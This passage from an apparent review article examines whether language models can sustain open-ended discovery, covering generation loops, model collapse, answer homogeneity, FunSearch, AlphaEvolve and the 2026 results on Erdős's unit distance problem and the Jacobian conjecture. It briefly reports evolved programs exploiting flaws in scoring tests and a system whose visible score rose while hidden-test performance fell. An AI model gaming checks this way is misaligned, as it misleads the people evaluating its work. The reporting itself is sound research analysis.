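1. The model learns from a fixed collection of data.
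2. The distribution of those data is learnable, since the model learned it.
3. An observer able to model the data will eventually learn everything about them that can be learned. Only irreducible randomness remains, as with the television that shows static.
4. From then on, no later output is harder to predict than earlier ones, so the novelty condition fails.

The conclusion applies only to an observer who can model the whole dataset, which no person can do. A model may therefore look open-ended to people on a broad subject, as Wikipedia did to the forgetful reader. Hughes and colleagues expected the limits to appear in narrower areas, and cited studies in which the models of the time planned badly. Those failures are weak evidence of a permanent limit because models have improved greatly since 2024.

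The fourth step holds if a fixed model's outputs are independent samples, like successive frames of static, but not for every way of using the model. In the random walk discussed earlier, later positions were harder to predict even though the observer understood the coin completely. A model that receives its own output as its next input could drift in a similar way. This would not make the model inventive, but an observer who knew it completely might still be unable to predict where a long run would lead.

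Hughes and colleagues make a more useful exception for context, the text a model receives before it answers. They suggest a model could keep recombining ideas in its context if some outside measure checked which combinations were valid. Suppose one in 10,000 of the programs a model writes is faster than any known program for the task. An observer who knew the model perfectly would know this rate, but would still have to run the programs to find the fast one. If that program then goes into the next prompt, the model starts from something its training data did not contain. The test has added information, so the fixed dataset no longer limits the whole system.

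The first step of the argument has also weakened. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that developers periodically retrain models on new data, some of which come from the models' own interactions with people and the world. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The training data then depend on what the model can currently do and on a check of the results. Many of the generated tasks in the previous section are used for this kind of training. A model trained this way is not simply a copy of a fixed dataset, although it becomes fixed again when training stops.

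A more practical version of the argument holds up better against these exceptions. Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone could efficiently collect, in advance, a dataset capable of producing an open-ended model, though they do not claim that such a dataset is impossible. People seldom record in full how ideas and inventions develop. A system also has to adapt to what it has already produced and to what its observers have learned. They recommend that the system build up its dataset as it runs, in a process closer to the scientific method.

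The argument is about whether a fixed model working alone can produce endless novelty. People often confuse it with three other claims: that models' outputs are alike, that loops of models converge, and that a model cannot produce anything new. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a model might give nearly the same answer 99 times and a brilliant one the hundredth time, and a loop might converge only because of its instructions.

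### Loops of images and programs

The best-known demonstration of convergence is *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025). The image generator Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a text prompt, the vision-language model LLaVA described the picture, and the description became the next prompt. Hintze and colleagues ran 700 such loops for 100 rounds each, from varied prompts and at seven settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choices.

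All the runs converged on generic pictures with 12 dominant motifs, such as stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors. Hintze and colleagues called the result "visual elevator music". Scimex's news summary of the work, *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, reports that loops built from four image generators and four describers showed the same pattern, and that longer starting prompts did not prevent it. In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures became consistent after about 100 rounds but sometimes jumped to another generic motif several hundred rounds later. Hintze attributed the motifs largely to the training images, which reflect what people like to photograph.

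Nothing in these loops rewarded an unusual picture, whereas visitors to Picbreeder chose which images to breed from. The result is strong evidence that these models drift towards common images when nobody selects, but we can infer little from it about what they could produce under selection.

Gurkan and colleagues removed selection to find out what a language model contributes as a mutation operator. They used a small programming language for steering an agent around a grid, with conditions, loops and actions such as turning left. At each step, they gave the model the current program and the rules of the language and asked it to write one mutated version. If the new program was invalid, the model tried again. Every valid program replaced its parent, regardless of quality, and each chain continued for 300 mutations.

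They counted the different programs in each chain and the different "skeletons", which keep a program's structure but ignore details such as which action it takes. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" has the same skeleton as "if there is a hazard ahead, turn right, otherwise do nothing".

The main experiment used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, for a total of 150 chains. In 71 percent of the chains, the model produced fewer than 100 different programs. In 87 percent, it produced fewer than 20 skeletons, so more than 93 percent of the mutations returned to a structure the chain had already visited. For comparison, Gurkan and colleagues ran 150 chains with random branch replacement from the same starting programs. They limited the depth of the program trees so that this method could not score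 well just by making programs longer.

The table shows averages over 30 repeated chains for four of the wordings, followed by the random method.

| Source of mutations | Different programs | Different skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked for "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Model asked for "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Model asked for a "slightly restructured" program | 44 | 16 |
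| Model asked for "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |
| Random branch replacement | About 270 | About 143 |

Part of the gap could come from the size of the changes. A model asked for a small mutation is less likely to replace a whole branch, which the random method does routinely. Small changes could still add up over 300 steps, but in most chains they did not. Many chains ended up moving back and forth between a few programs, and in one example the model alternated between the same two for most of the run. The prompt contained only the current program, so the model had no record of what it had already tried.

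Gurkan and colleagues also compared seven models, using four wordings and one starting program. In one chain, Claude Sonnet 4 produced only six different programs, all with the same skeleton. With reasoning switched on, which lets a model work through a problem before answering, GPT-5 Mini produced 225 different skeletons in its best chain and never repeated a program. They tested two models both with and without reasoning, and both produced more variety with it. They ran only one chain for each combination of model and wording, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

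The study gives good evidence that a language model can be a surprisingly repetitive mutation operator, and that the variety of its output depends heavily on the prompt's wording and the model used. It doesn't show whether the variants were useful, because Gurkan and colleagues did not run the programs to compare their behaviour. Random replacement produced many skeletons, but a system that needs working improvements might do better with fewer, more sensible changes.

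### When text keeps changing

When a language model repeatedly rewrites its own text, the output can also settle into repetition or keep changing. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), models repeatedly rephrased a sentence, given only the latest version each time. With greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word or word fragment, the chains usually fell into a short cycle. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue".

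With random sampling, many chains kept producing new sentences. Geng and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for 500 steps on 150 sentences each from collections of book summaries, film scripts and news. Between steps 451 and 500, about two thirds of the book summary and film script chains and about three quarters of the news chains still produced at least one sentence that had not appeared before.

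New sentences became less frequent as the chains went on. The average chain produced 24 to 31 different sentences in the first 50 steps, depending on the collection, but only about 9 to 15 new ones per 50 steps over the remaining 450. The count treats any change of wording as a new sentence, so a chain could score well without expressing any new ideas. Alternating between two prompts increased the number of different sentences but did not stop old ones from returning.

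The instruction can matter more than the model. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, gave the same small model the same sentence about music and ran two loops of 50 steps. When the instruction was to make the sentence more fluent without changing its meaning, the text settled into a narrow range of meanings. When the instruction was to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea, the text's meaning kept changing and formed no stable cluster. The experiment is tiny, but it shows that convergence is not inevitable, and that an instruction to preserve meaning nearly guarantees it.

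Outside input can also redirect a loop that has settled. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, inserted new text into running loops and found that it could have a lasting effect on their direction, especially if the model continued to see the full history. However, two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different places about 35 percent of the time, so the inserted text is not always the cause when a loop changes direction.

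The evidence therefore suggests that loops often converge when they have no selection, little memory and no outside input, but the wording, the sampling method and the model can each prevent this. Most open-ended algorithms have at least selection and memory, since they keep an archive and select from it.

### Training on a model's own output

In all these loops, the model stayed the same. Model collapse, by contrast, happens when developers train models on text that earlier models generated. Unusual material becomes rarer with each generation, and the outputs lose variety.

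*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compares this with how languages change as each generation learns from the last. A mathematical result from research on language change shows that, under certain assumptions, a long chain of learners ends up reflecting the expectations every learner started with, whatever the first one was taught. Hintze's lighthouses fit this pattern.

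Guo and colleagues tested the comparison with two models of about seven billion parameters. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This score rose to a peak of 0.47 within three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

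Geng and colleagues also tried discarding 30 percent of the passages in each generation. Discarding passages at random did not preserve the structure of the language, but it was preserved when a separate model judged whether a reader could get consistent information from each passage and the worst were discarded. The result concerns the structure of language rather than new ideas, but it shows that the choice of what to keep can change the outcome of a training loop. They also note later work suggesting that collapse is less severe under realistic conditions and that mixing in human data can reduce it.

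Even a reliable check does not guarantee progress beyond what is already known. *Moving the Mean Toward the Known Good, Not Beyond It* (Ono Filho, 2026) tested this on bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few containers as possible. An eight-billion-parameter language model wrote rules for choosing a container, and a program measured how many more containers each rule used than a theoretical minimum. Ono Filho trained the model on its best rules, had it write more, and repeated the cycle five times. Ono Filho also trained a control model on a random sample of its own valid rules.

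The table shows the average excess after five cycles on problem variants not used for training. The last column comes from three repetitions of the experiment and shows how many rules beat the classic methods "best fit" and "first fit".

| Model | Average excess | Rules that beat the classic methods |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5.6% | 1 of 147 |
| Trained on its best rules | 3.9% | 0 of 432 |
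| Trained on a random sample of its rules | 7.0% | 14 of 529 |

Training on successes made the typical rule much better, but the best rules only matched the classic methods. The random control produced worse rules on average but occasionally a slightly better one. The numbers and margins are too small to conclude that random training is a good way to find improvements. But the experiment does illustrate how training a model on the best of its own output can concentrate it on well-known solutions.

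The same concern applies to reinforcement learning. Ono Filho cites a study that found it makes a model more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts, while the range of problems the model can solve in many attempts stays the same or shrinks. Other studies he cites increased both the success rate within a few attempts and the range of solvable problems, by guiding the model through a curriculum or rewarding it for exploring. Reinforcement learning does not rely on the fixed dataset in Hughes and colleagues' argument, but whether it expands what a model can do seems to depend on how researchers choose the tasks and rewards.

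### How alike the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argued that language models give similar answers even to questions with no single right answer. They collected about 26,000 real requests of this kind and sampled many responses from each model. They compared responses by the similarity of their embeddings, which has a maximum of 1.

In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar responses. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took 50 responses from each of 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would have come from a single model if every model had its own distinct way of answering.

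Jiang and colleagues' most famous example was a request for a metaphor about time. In the original version of the paper, they said the responses formed just two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In an October 2026 revision, they call the weaver cluster secondary.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, disputed this description. They repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and reanalysed responses from 43 models in the original study. Several clustering methods produced more than two clusters in both sets. When a language model labelled the metaphors by reading the text, rivers appeared in 80.5 percent of the new responses and 90.2 percent of the original ones. Weaving appeared in only 3.3 percent of the original ones. The rest contained many uncommon metaphors, such as time as a thief or a glacier.

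A single metaphor dominates even more than the two-cluster description suggested, so this correction doesn't make the models look especially creative, but it does show that alternatives exist. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it makes the lack of variety look worse than it usually is.

Their more important objection is to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared responses to the same request with responses to different requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used as their baseline responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They identified different ideas by clustering the embeddings and, separately, by having a language model read the text.

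| Responses compared | Median similarity | Share of pairs above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | About 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (by clustering) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, different ideas (by reading) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, same model (original study) | – | 61% |

Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request in a similar style. Even so, pairs from the original study exceed a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs that express different ideas.

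Schaeffer and colleagues also pointed out that nobody had compared the models with people, who have likened time to a river since antiquity. They tried to collect human responses but suspected that language models had written most of them.

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared how similar answers are among models and among people. They used 390 prompts in 13 languages from a collection that already contained volunteers' answers, and sampled 50 answers to each from 23 models. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, and the models' answers were more alike in every language except Basque.

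The study had only about three human answers per prompt. The models' answers were also roughly four times as long as the human ones, although shortening them hardly changed the gap between one model and the human group. Incoherent text can also score as diverse on these measures, as it did for some of the smallest models in Japanese and Basque. The study still supports the claim that models' answers are more alike than people's, though the difference is smaller than the original baseline implied.

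Jiang and colleagues originally concluded that the lack of diversity had to be fixed in training, after a sampling method meant to increase diversity made little difference. Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the request. For example, they asked for a creative metaphor, or told the model to imagine what most language models would write and do something else. All five rewordings generally increased the variety of the responses' embeddings. The best one, which cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, more than tripled a measure of how many independent ways the responses differed.

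The effect on ideas was weaker. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. The effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that was not statistically significant. More responses were also impossible to classify. Prompting makes the usual answer less dominant, but these results don't show that it elicits ideas a model would otherwise never produce.

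### Whether a model can produce anything new

Similarity scores and convergent loops describe a model's usual behaviour, but an evolutionary search can use rare outputs if it can identify them.

If a model produces a useful variant once in every 100 answers, 459 independent attempts give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. At one in a million, the same chance takes about 4.6 million attempts. A model that concentrates on familiar answers therefore makes a search longer, and beyond some point impractical. But two models whose answers are equally similar on average could differ greatly in how often they write something exceptional, so average similarity does not measure how rare the useful answers are.

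None of the studies above supports the claim that a language model cannot produce anything new. Without further training, the small model in Ono Filho's experiment wrote a rule that beat both classic methods, though narrowly beating two simple methods is a low standard for novelty. The fixed-dataset argument concerns only whether novelty can continue forever for an observer who has learned everything the training data can teach. A model could still make many discoveries before reaching that limit.

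Finding rare successes also requires a reliable way to tell them from failures. A computer can test millions of packing rules by counting the containers each one uses, but no comparable test exists for choosing the best metaphor about time.

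## Solving hard problems and the question of sustained discovery

Since 2023, researchers have paired language models with automatic tests that pick out their rare successes. The process runs in a loop in which a model proposes a program, a computer runs and scores it, a database stores it, and the best stored programs go into the next prompt. By late 2026, AI had solved famous open problems, partly with such loops and partly with more capable models without them.

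These results show that AI can make important discoveries. To judge whether a system would keep making them by itself, it also helps to know who posed each problem, who or what judged the answer, and whether the system then pursued a question of its own.

### FunSearch

The forerunner of these systems is Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied to several open problems. A person supplies a program that scores solutions and a second program with one important function left for FunSearch to improve. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

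1. It picks two earlier versions of the function from its database, favouring high-scoring and short ones.
2. It shows them to a language model in order of score, and the model writes the next version.
3. A computer runs the new version and discards it if it fails, takes too long or gives an invalid answer.
4. The database stores the remaining versions with their scores.

FunSearch's database keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a top program from a surviving island. This gives promising lines of search more time without letting one early success take over every island.

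One test of FunSearch was the cap set problem. Each point has *n* coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2, and counting wraps around from 2 to 0. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points and far too many possible sets to check. FunSearch evolved a function that gives each point a priority, and a fixed procedure added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. In 4 of 140 runs, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before.

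A related result also depended on people. The capacity measures how fast the largest cap sets grow with the number of dimensions. FunSearch raised the best lower bound on the capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the winning program, noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically, and restricted the search to symmetric solutions. The restricted search raised the bound to 2.2202, still well below the best upper bound of 2.756.

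FunSearch also wrote rules for bin packing, the problem on which Ono Filho's small model only narrowly beat the classic methods. On the largest instances in one standard collection, FunSearch's rule used 2.47 percent more containers than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94 percent for best fit. On a simulated set of 100,000 items, the excess was 0.03 percent for FunSearch's rule and 3.79 percent for best fit.

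Romera-Paredes and colleagues said the method works best with a fast test, a score that reflects partial progress, and a part of the program that can evolve separately. They considered theorem proving out of scope because it was unclear how to score an unfinished proof.

### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, extended the loop to much larger programs.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
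|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function of 10 to 20 lines | A file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Attempts needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to test one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| Goals | One score | Several scores at once |

The user writes the scoring program, supplies a simple starting solution and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. Each prompt contains a parent program, several others for inspiration, their scores and any background the user provides. The model usually rewrites particular passages instead of the whole program. In the 2025 experiments, a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplied many suggestions, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones. AlphaEvolve can run easy tests on new programs first and harder ones only if they pass. The database combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites so that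 good but unusual programs can stay in it.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, or grids of numbers, with fewer multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for such methods, and the program found one that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. This was the first improvement in 56 years among methods that also work on larger matrices by dividing them into blocks. A catalogue at the University of Lille includes a later variant that needs no complex coefficients.

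Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known constructions on about 75 percent of them and beat them on about 20 percent. According to Google Cloud, a scheduling rule it found recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made one component of Gemini's training 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent.

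Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, pointed out in a review that nobody outside Google could yet use or study AlphaEvolve. Other researchers have since built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so the method does not depend on anything only Google has.

### A trial on 67 problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test of AlphaEvolve, which the mathematician Terence Tao joined. Across 67 problems, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution for most, improved on it for several and fell short for others.

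For most problems, each evolved program was itself a search method with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far. One slow call to a language model could therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. Programs that made large improvements tended to succeed early in a run, and those that made fine adjustments succeeded later.

Expert advice made a large difference to AlphaEvolve's results. One problem was to find the smallest set of points in a finite plane of *q*² points such that every point in the plane has a line through it whose other points all belong to the set. Without help, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out roughly *q* log *q* points. The researchers then told it that a set leaving out about *q*<sup>3/2</sup> points was possible, but not how to build one, and it eventually found several. For *q* of about 10,000, ignoring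 constant factors, this is an increase from about 92,000 omitted points to a million.

AlphaEvolve also exploited mistakes in the tests. If a condition had to hold everywhere but the scoring program checked it only at certain points, an evolved program could pass the check and break the condition elsewhere. Georgiev and colleagues therefore consider the design of the test critical. They usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months refining their goals and scoring rules as early results revealed constraints they had not stated.

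Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were already within reach but that nobody had taken the time to look for. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. They were judging AlphaEvolve in 2025, and other AI systems solved problems of that kind the following year.

### How gains change during a run

A loop's best score can keep rising whether or not the loop is still producing new ideas. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined this using 121 recorded runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The runs lasted 100 rounds each and covered six mathematical tasks and ten programming contest problems.

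They describe the typical run as "jackpot-then-flat", with a few large gains and many rounds that contribute nothing to the final result. The best program appeared about halfway through the typical contest run and about three quarters of the way through the typical mathematical run, so many of the mathematical runs were still improving fairly late. The winning program was usually only four to six generations from the starting one.

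The late improvements in mathematics were often less inventive than they looked. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and adjusted only their numerical settings, using 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program did at least as well as the run's final best. Banzhaf and colleagues would call such gains variation.

In a typical run, about 30 percent of the lines a system added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier, often only five rounds before. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Changes to a program's overall design improved the score more often than other edits did, but the models put more effort into adjusting numbers.

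Scores could also rise without real progress. On one contest problem, a system called ShinkaEvolve improved its visible score but lost 1,610 rating points on hidden tests. Another system, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606 points on the same tests.

A hundred rounds is a short run compared with the thousands of attempts AlphaEvolve may use, and a longer one could find another large gain. But the loop still depends on someone or something else to provide the next problem.

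### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points, among *n* points in a plane, can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with points a fifth of a unit apart does better, because each point far from the edge has 12 others exactly one unit away. Four of these are five steps along a row or column. The other eight are three steps in one direction and four in the other, which is the same distance because 3² + 4² = 5². With a spacing of 1/65, each point far from the edge has 36 others one unit away.

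Erdős showed that well-chosen grids give about *n*<sup>1 + *C*/log log *n*</sup> pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could give substantially more pairs.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least *n*<sup>1 + δ</sup> pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

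Erdős's grids are related to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model's proof replaces the Gaussian integers with a sequence of increasingly large number systems that contain many more numbers of length 1. Adding one of these numbers to a point gives another point exactly one unit away, so having many of them produces many unit distances.

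Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* which parts of the disproof were new. Number theorists already knew that suitable sequences of number systems existed, and had counted numbers of length 1 within a single fixed system. A novel step was to let the system keep growing. One passage in the model's reasoning ends, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Most experts had probably believed the conjecture, so looking for a counterexample was less natural.

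OpenAI's staff gave the model this problem as part of a collection of problems posed by Erdős. The model was general-purpose, with no special search procedure for proofs, and it generated the mathematics in a single attempt. Outside mathematicians judged the answer. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes an AI system that then translated the proof into 14,831 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean version assumes two earlier theorems, whose statements the researchers compared with the original sources by hand.

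Mathematicians chose most of the next questions. Sawin simplified part of the argument. The day after the announcement, Mixon asked on the website MathOverflow how large the exponent could be, according to *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026), which continues that work. Another team gave the original problem to a system of cooperating AI agents with no internet access. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that the system arrived at the same central approach over 15 rounds. This is good evidence that the first success was not a fluke of one model, but people chose the problem for the second system too.

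### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take a point with several complex coordinates to another such point using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. If a number called the Jacobian determinant is never zero, the map sends distinct points that are close enough together to different places. The conjecture was that distant points must then also go to different places. In July 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, Levent Alpöge, used the AI model Claude Fable 5 to find a map in three dimensions that breaks this rule:

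*F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = ( (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),
*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),
2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z* )

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). A student can check this with a page of algebra.

Finding the map is far harder than checking it. Tao explained why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog *What's new*. For the determinant of a map like this to be constant, about 1,300 coefficients must cancel, but each of the map's three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed.

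Mathematicians later found a geometric explanation. The map is closely related to multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. This accounts for the three points, although Tao still had no fully satisfying explanation for one step. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

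People again posed the problem. According to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), the announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. Computer-checked proofs in two formal languages appeared the same day. Mathematicians then explained the result and considered what else it implied.

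Claude did not automatically remember its own success. John D. Cook's *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that when Cook asked Claude about the conjecture a couple of days later, Claude answered that it was still open.

### When AI did almost everything except choose the problem

A smaller result from the 67-problem trial involved AI at more stages. A Kakeya set in a finite space contains a line in every direction, and mathematicians want to make such sets as small as possible. In three dimensions, with *p* possible values for each coordinate, AlphaEvolve found sets of at most *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8 points for infinitely many primes *p*, which slightly improves on the previous bound. For *p* = 5, that is 53 of the space's 125 points.

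Another AI system, Deep Think, proved that AlphaEvolve's construction works, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. Georgiev and colleagues chose the problem and connected the three systems. They then moved on to four dimensions. AlphaProof could not handle the more advanced mathematics in that proof, so they checked it themselves.

The table compares these cases with FunSearch's work on cap sets.

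| Result | Who chose the problem | What judged the answer | Who took it further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap sets | Researchers | A scoring program | Researchers who noticed a symmetry |
| Kakeya sets | Researchers | A scoring program and a computer-checked proof | Researchers who tried more dimensions |
| Unit distances | Erdős, then OpenAI staff | Mathematicians, then a computer-checked proof | Mathematicians, some using AI |
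| Jacobian conjecture | Mathematicians | Simple algebra and computer-checked proofs | Mathematicians |

By late 2026, AI's record of solved problems was much longer than this. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists ten results by OpenAI's internal Astra model on longstanding problems. Astra showed that some infinite groups cannot be approximated by rearrangements of finite sets. It also disproved a conjecture by Alain Connes about recovering certain groups from algebras built from them. Other OpenAI models solved many more of Erdős's problems. In response to this success, the paper calls for more unsolved, worthwhile problems on which to test such systems.

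### Systems that choose their own questions

Programs have proposed mathematical conjectures for decades, including an early one called Graffiti that Georgiev and colleagues mention. A program can easily generate true statements without end, for example by listing sums, and a proof checker accepts dull theorems as well as deep ones. A system that chooses its own questions must therefore decide which ones are worth asking, a problem that Zhang and colleagues tried to solve for learnable tasks in OMNI. Many of the task generators described earlier choose new problems, but mainly to train an agent, and their designers fix the kind of problem in advance.

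In 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced the AI Scientist, which uses a language model to propose an idea for a machine learning experiment, write the code, run it and write a paper. A language model then reviews the paper, and the ideas and results can inform the next proposal, so in principle the system can keep generating its own research questions.

In the first version, though, people chose the general topics and wrote a code template for each. The automatic reviewer was also less reliable than a proof checker, because a well-written paper can describe an unimportant idea or a faulty experiment. In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three papers by a later version to a machine learning workshop, and human reviewers scored one highly enough for acceptance. Staff had picked the three from a larger number, and workshops accept more modest work than main conferences do. The result is reasonable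 evidence that the system's best papers had become respectable, but it is little evidence about the quality of the rest or about whether the system would produce better ones if it continued alone.

In September 2026, Sakana AI (2026) still saw a large gap between AI and biological intelligence. It wrote that current AI systems "falter badly in the face of genuinely novel situations", whereas biological intelligence can explore through self-directed, open-ended curiosity. Sakana AI had a reason to stress these shortcomings, because it was introducing a research group that looks for alternatives to current methods. Its claim about novel situations also fits poorly with the mathematical results of the preceding months. Its point about self-directed curiosity is stronger, because people gave the AI systems behind those results their problems to solve.

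### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, made a more fundamental objection in a talk called "AI Creativity and Discovery". Two articles set out the argument: The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) and The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. It runs roughly as follows:

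1. Discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention. Something must produce new ideas, find out which are good, and keep those.
2. Supervised learning trains a generative model to produce outputs that resemble its examples.
3. When an output is good, the credit usually belongs to the examples. When it is truly new, it goes beyond them, and the model has no means of evaluating it. If the question was factual, people call such an output a hallucination.
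4. A model of this kind therefore can't make genuine discoveries by itself.

Sutton illustrated the third step with an old joke among researchers about work that is novel and good, but not in the same places. He called the overall claim "new and possibly controversial" and applied it to every large language model and every image and video generator.

FunSearch fits the first part of the argument well. Its language model never learned from the results of the search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues described the model as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". A separate program evaluated them, and a database kept the best. The model could not have identified which of its roughly one million attempts contained a record-breaking cap set.

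FunSearch also shows that the conclusion rules out little in practice. The model wrote the winning program, and a short scoring program supplied the evaluation that the model lacked. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the system made a discovery, because some count the whole loop as the system, while others count only the model and credit it with supplying the variation.

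The Context accepts that discovery needs evaluation, but argues that Sutton's own counterexamples undermine his verdict on language models. Another reply is that developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, which contains all three of Sutton's ingredients. Models trained this way no longer fit the description in his second step.

The unit distance result makes the broad version of Sutton's claim hard to defend. A general-purpose reasoning model produced a correct and important proof in a single attempt, with no outside program scoring its ideas along the way. It must have distinguished promising ideas from unpromising ones well enough to complete a long argument. Sutton could answer that OpenAI did not create this ability by supervised learning alone. That would defend the narrow version of his claim, but that version has little bearing on the most capable language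 models of 2026.

### Whether the results of 2026 are sustained novelty

Sutton's argument concerns whether a model can discover anything at all. A separate argument holds that AI's record of results already shows continuing discovery. By Davis's count, FunSearch succeeded on four mathematical problems and AlphaEvolve on thirteen, not counting its variants of matrix multiplication. The results of 2026 were more numerous and far more important. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt called the unit distance proof the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself. The Jacobian conjecture was settled two months later.

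This sequence plausibly meets Hughes and colleagues' definition, with mathematicians as the observers. The results surprised mathematicians, since many experts had expected the unit distance conjecture to be true. Mathematicians could also learn from the results. Thomas Bloom, who helped check the proof, expected number theorists to start looking closely at other open problems in geometry. The definition does not require a system to choose its own problems.

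Requiring AI to pose its own questions may also be unfair. Many human mathematicians spend their careers on questions that others posed, and people still credit them with discoveries. People have left so many open problems that AI could keep working through them for a long time. On this view, depending on human questions would eventually limit AI, but not soon.

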